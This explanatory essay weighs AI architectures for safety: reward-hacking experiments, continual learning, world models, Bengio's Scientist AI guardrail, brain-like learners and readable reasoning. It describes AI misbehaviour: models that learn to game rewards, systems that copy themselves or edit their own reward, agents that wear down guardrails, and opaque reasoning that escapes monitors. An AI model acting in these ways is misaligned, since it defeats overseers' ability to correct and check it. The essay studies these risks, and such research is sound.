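Another part of Jose and Stastny's experiment shows that what a model says about cheating can be a badly misleading guide to how it will respond to more training. They trained Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a way for developers to find and fix flaws, hoping this would have the same protective effect as permission to cheat. When questioned, the model described reward hacking favourably, even when they argued with it. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than in any of the five runs without the documents.

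Jose and Stastny trained the model on tasks designed to reward cheating, so this isn't a direct test of continual learning. They also studied only one model. When they used similar documents to link cheating with a previously unrelated style of moral reasoning, the later training did have the intended effect. They conclude that this method creates new associations more easily than it replaces old ones.

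Supervision would also get harder. Suppose an AI has spent six months building a company. A less capable AI can't judge one of its decisions without knowing what the first AI has learned about the customers, the staff and the earlier plans. Byrnes therefore thinks checking 0.1% of the decisions would take nearly as much work as checking all of them.

Continual learning could improve safety in one respect. A fixed model that has learned slightly the wrong goal will keep pursuing it in every new situation. In a continual learner, the reward can correct the mistake as soon as the system acts on it. Byrnes accepts this but lists exceptions. For example, if the system copies itself onto other computers or edits its own reward, the correction would come too late. Correction also helps only if the reward is right.

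Developers could compromise by letting a system learn for a week, then testing the new version and going back to the old one if it fails. That would slow the learning down, but it would still be much faster than waiting for the next model. Today's models already adapt a little through their context, but this is easier to undo, because clearing the context restores the model that the developer tested.

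### Would a world model be easier to control?

LeCun argues that world models would be more controllable as well as more capable than language models. His design chooses between plans by predicting their results, so engineers could set its goal and build limits into its search for a plan. A kitchen robot, for example, could reject a plan if it predicts that it would touch a person while holding a knife.

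This approach is sensible when engineers can state the limit precisely and the predictions are accurate. Both conditions get harder to meet as the system becomes more general. A rule against touching people is fairly easy to write, but one against misleading them is much harder, and a system that plans well may find actions that satisfy the written rule but not its purpose.

Planning also makes errors in the world model more dangerous. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that one in every 10,000 dangerous plans is safe. If the planner considers a million dangerous plans, about 100 of them will pass as safe. If one of those is quicker than the safe plans, the planner will tend to choose it.

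JEPA's abstract summaries might also leave out a detail that a safety limit depends on. Because the summaries aren't in words, people couldn't read the system's plans as they can read a chain of thought. According to Transformer, the underlying technology is limited for now to fairly short, specific tasks, so there is little evidence about how controllable a general version would be.

Byrnes is generally suspicious of such claims. He writes that nearly everyone he can think of who is trying to replace language models with something more powerful describes the work in safety-sounding terms such as "controllability" or "robustness". He thinks they are mostly sincere but mistaken.

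### An AI that explains but doesn't act

Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the 2014 paper that introduced attention, proposes a different solution with his colleagues in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They want developers to concentrate on a "Scientist AI" that has no goals of its own and takes no actions. It would help researchers understand the world, including how to make AI safer. It could also act as a guardrail for AI agents by estimating the chance of harm before an agent did something risky. Other software could then block the action if the estimate was too high.

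A Scientist AI, which would only answer questions, would avoid some of the problems with rewards because nobody would train it to get things done. One objection is that people could easily turn it into an agent. A short program could repeatedly query it for the action most likely to achieve some goal, carry out that action and feed back the result. The combined system would then pursue the goal, even though the Scientist AI still only answered questions.

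A guardrail has a weakness similar to that of the limits on a planner. It has to judge actions proposed by an agent that may be more capable than it is, and an agent that keeps trying will eventually propose something harmful that the guardrail misjudges. The guardrail would probably stop many accidents, but it would be less reliable against an agent trying to get past it.

Byrnes argues that preferences about future results make an AI both powerful and dangerous, because the best way to achieve something ambitious is to aim for it. If he is right, a system without such preferences would be less useful for long projects, and companies that wanted the work done would still build agents. The guardrail would then be the more important half of the proposal.

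### Would a brain-like learner be more dangerous?

Byrnes thinks the brain-like AI he expects would be much more dangerous than a language model because it would learn what to do entirely from rewards. Observing people would only teach it facts.

Byrnes gives the example of seeing a man queue for ice cream. Someone with no social instincts would learn that queuing leads to ice cream, but wouldn't feel any wish to fit in or to be fair to the others. Most people do feel this, and Byrnes thinks evolution built these feelings into the brain's reward system. A brain-like AI would lack them unless programmers wrote something similar, which nobody knows how to do. Rewarding the AI for how it behaves isn't enough, because an AI that avoids doing harm and one that avoids getting caught can earn the same reward.

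Byrnes also expects this kind of AI to arrive suddenly. He guesses that one gaming GPU could train it to human level. Once the method does anything impressive, getting far beyond human ability might take only 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most about two calendar years. *AI 2027*, a forecast based on language models, has researchers (mostly AIs) doing millions of person-years of work to make the same progress. If Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of groups could train such a system, and there would be hardly any time to study a weak version before a strong one existed.

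These estimates depend mostly on his judgement about an algorithm that nobody has found. In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, one reader said only intuition supported the controversial claims. Another expected a language model with extra parts, not an entirely new kind of AI. Such a system would keep much of what it learned from human text, and perhaps its readable reasoning. The first continual learners may also learn badly, which would give people some warning.

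The brain also gives some reason for hope, since most people care about others. Byrnes guesses that the instincts behind this would fit into dozens or hundreds of lines of code. Programmers could write an AI's reward function directly, which is one reason he is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky. But he thinks they need to work out what to write before anyone discovers the learning algorithm, because there might not be time afterwards.

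### A small effect on the date and a large one on safety

The choice of whether to use looped transformers can matter much more for safety than for timing. Saving 50% to 90% of the compute is a 2- to 10-fold gain in efficiency. If that saving applied in full to training, giving it up would delay advanced AI by 0.5 to 1.6 years at the 4.1-fold growth rate used earlier. In return, people might still be able to read how the most capable systems reason.

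If the interchangeability claim is true, and several architectures reach the same ability with similar amounts of compute, developers can choose the one that is easiest to oversee and lose little time. This choice is worth making even if the dataset determines behaviour, as Betker claims, because two models with the same knowledge can differ in how much of their reasoning passes through text, depending on their architecture.

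The discovery claim is less encouraging. If some company is bound to find an efficient but opaque method once it has enough compute, one developer's refusal to use it won't stop others from using it. And if only one kind of algorithm can produce advanced AI, developers can't choose a safer kind instead. Byrnes's brain-like learner would be such a case, and the algorithm would then determine both when advanced AI arrives and how dangerous it is.

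### Can developers afford the safer choice?

If every developer accepted a delay of up to 1.6 years, the world would lose fairly little. But the delay could ruin a company that accepted it alone, because revenue seems to fall steeply when a company's models lag. Its rivals could also offer cheaper answers, and Kahn notes that many business customers already complain about the cost of the best models.

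Another commercial benefit of hiding the reasoning is that it makes a model harder to copy. Companies can train a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one, and written reasoning makes this easier. American AI companies and the US government have accused Chinese companies of copying models this way. A developer might therefore prefer latent reasoning, which isn't written out, even if it saved no compute.

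Some safer choices take almost no effort, such as adding a sentence or two during training to tell a model that cheating is acceptable. Repairing faulty tests takes work, but it also makes the model better at programming, since only real solutions then earn a reward. Competition therefore gives companies good reasons to repair the tests, but it discourages them from giving up large compute savings or an ability that customers want, such as learning on the job.

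Many of the experts Kahn interviewed or quoted worried less about Astra itself than about what would come next. Kokotajlo told Pachocki that "even if OpenAI doesn’t go further, others might", and urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said before Pachocki's reply that the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

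Korbak and colleagues had suggested a milder rule in 2025, under which developers would consider whether to go ahead with an architecture whose reasoning people can't monitor, and explain the decision publicly if they release the model. Outsiders would then know about the decision, but developers would still be under pressure to use such architectures. A binding standard would have to limit how much a model can compute between readable steps. Companies would also have to let someone check, because customers can't tell from the answers how many times a model has looped.
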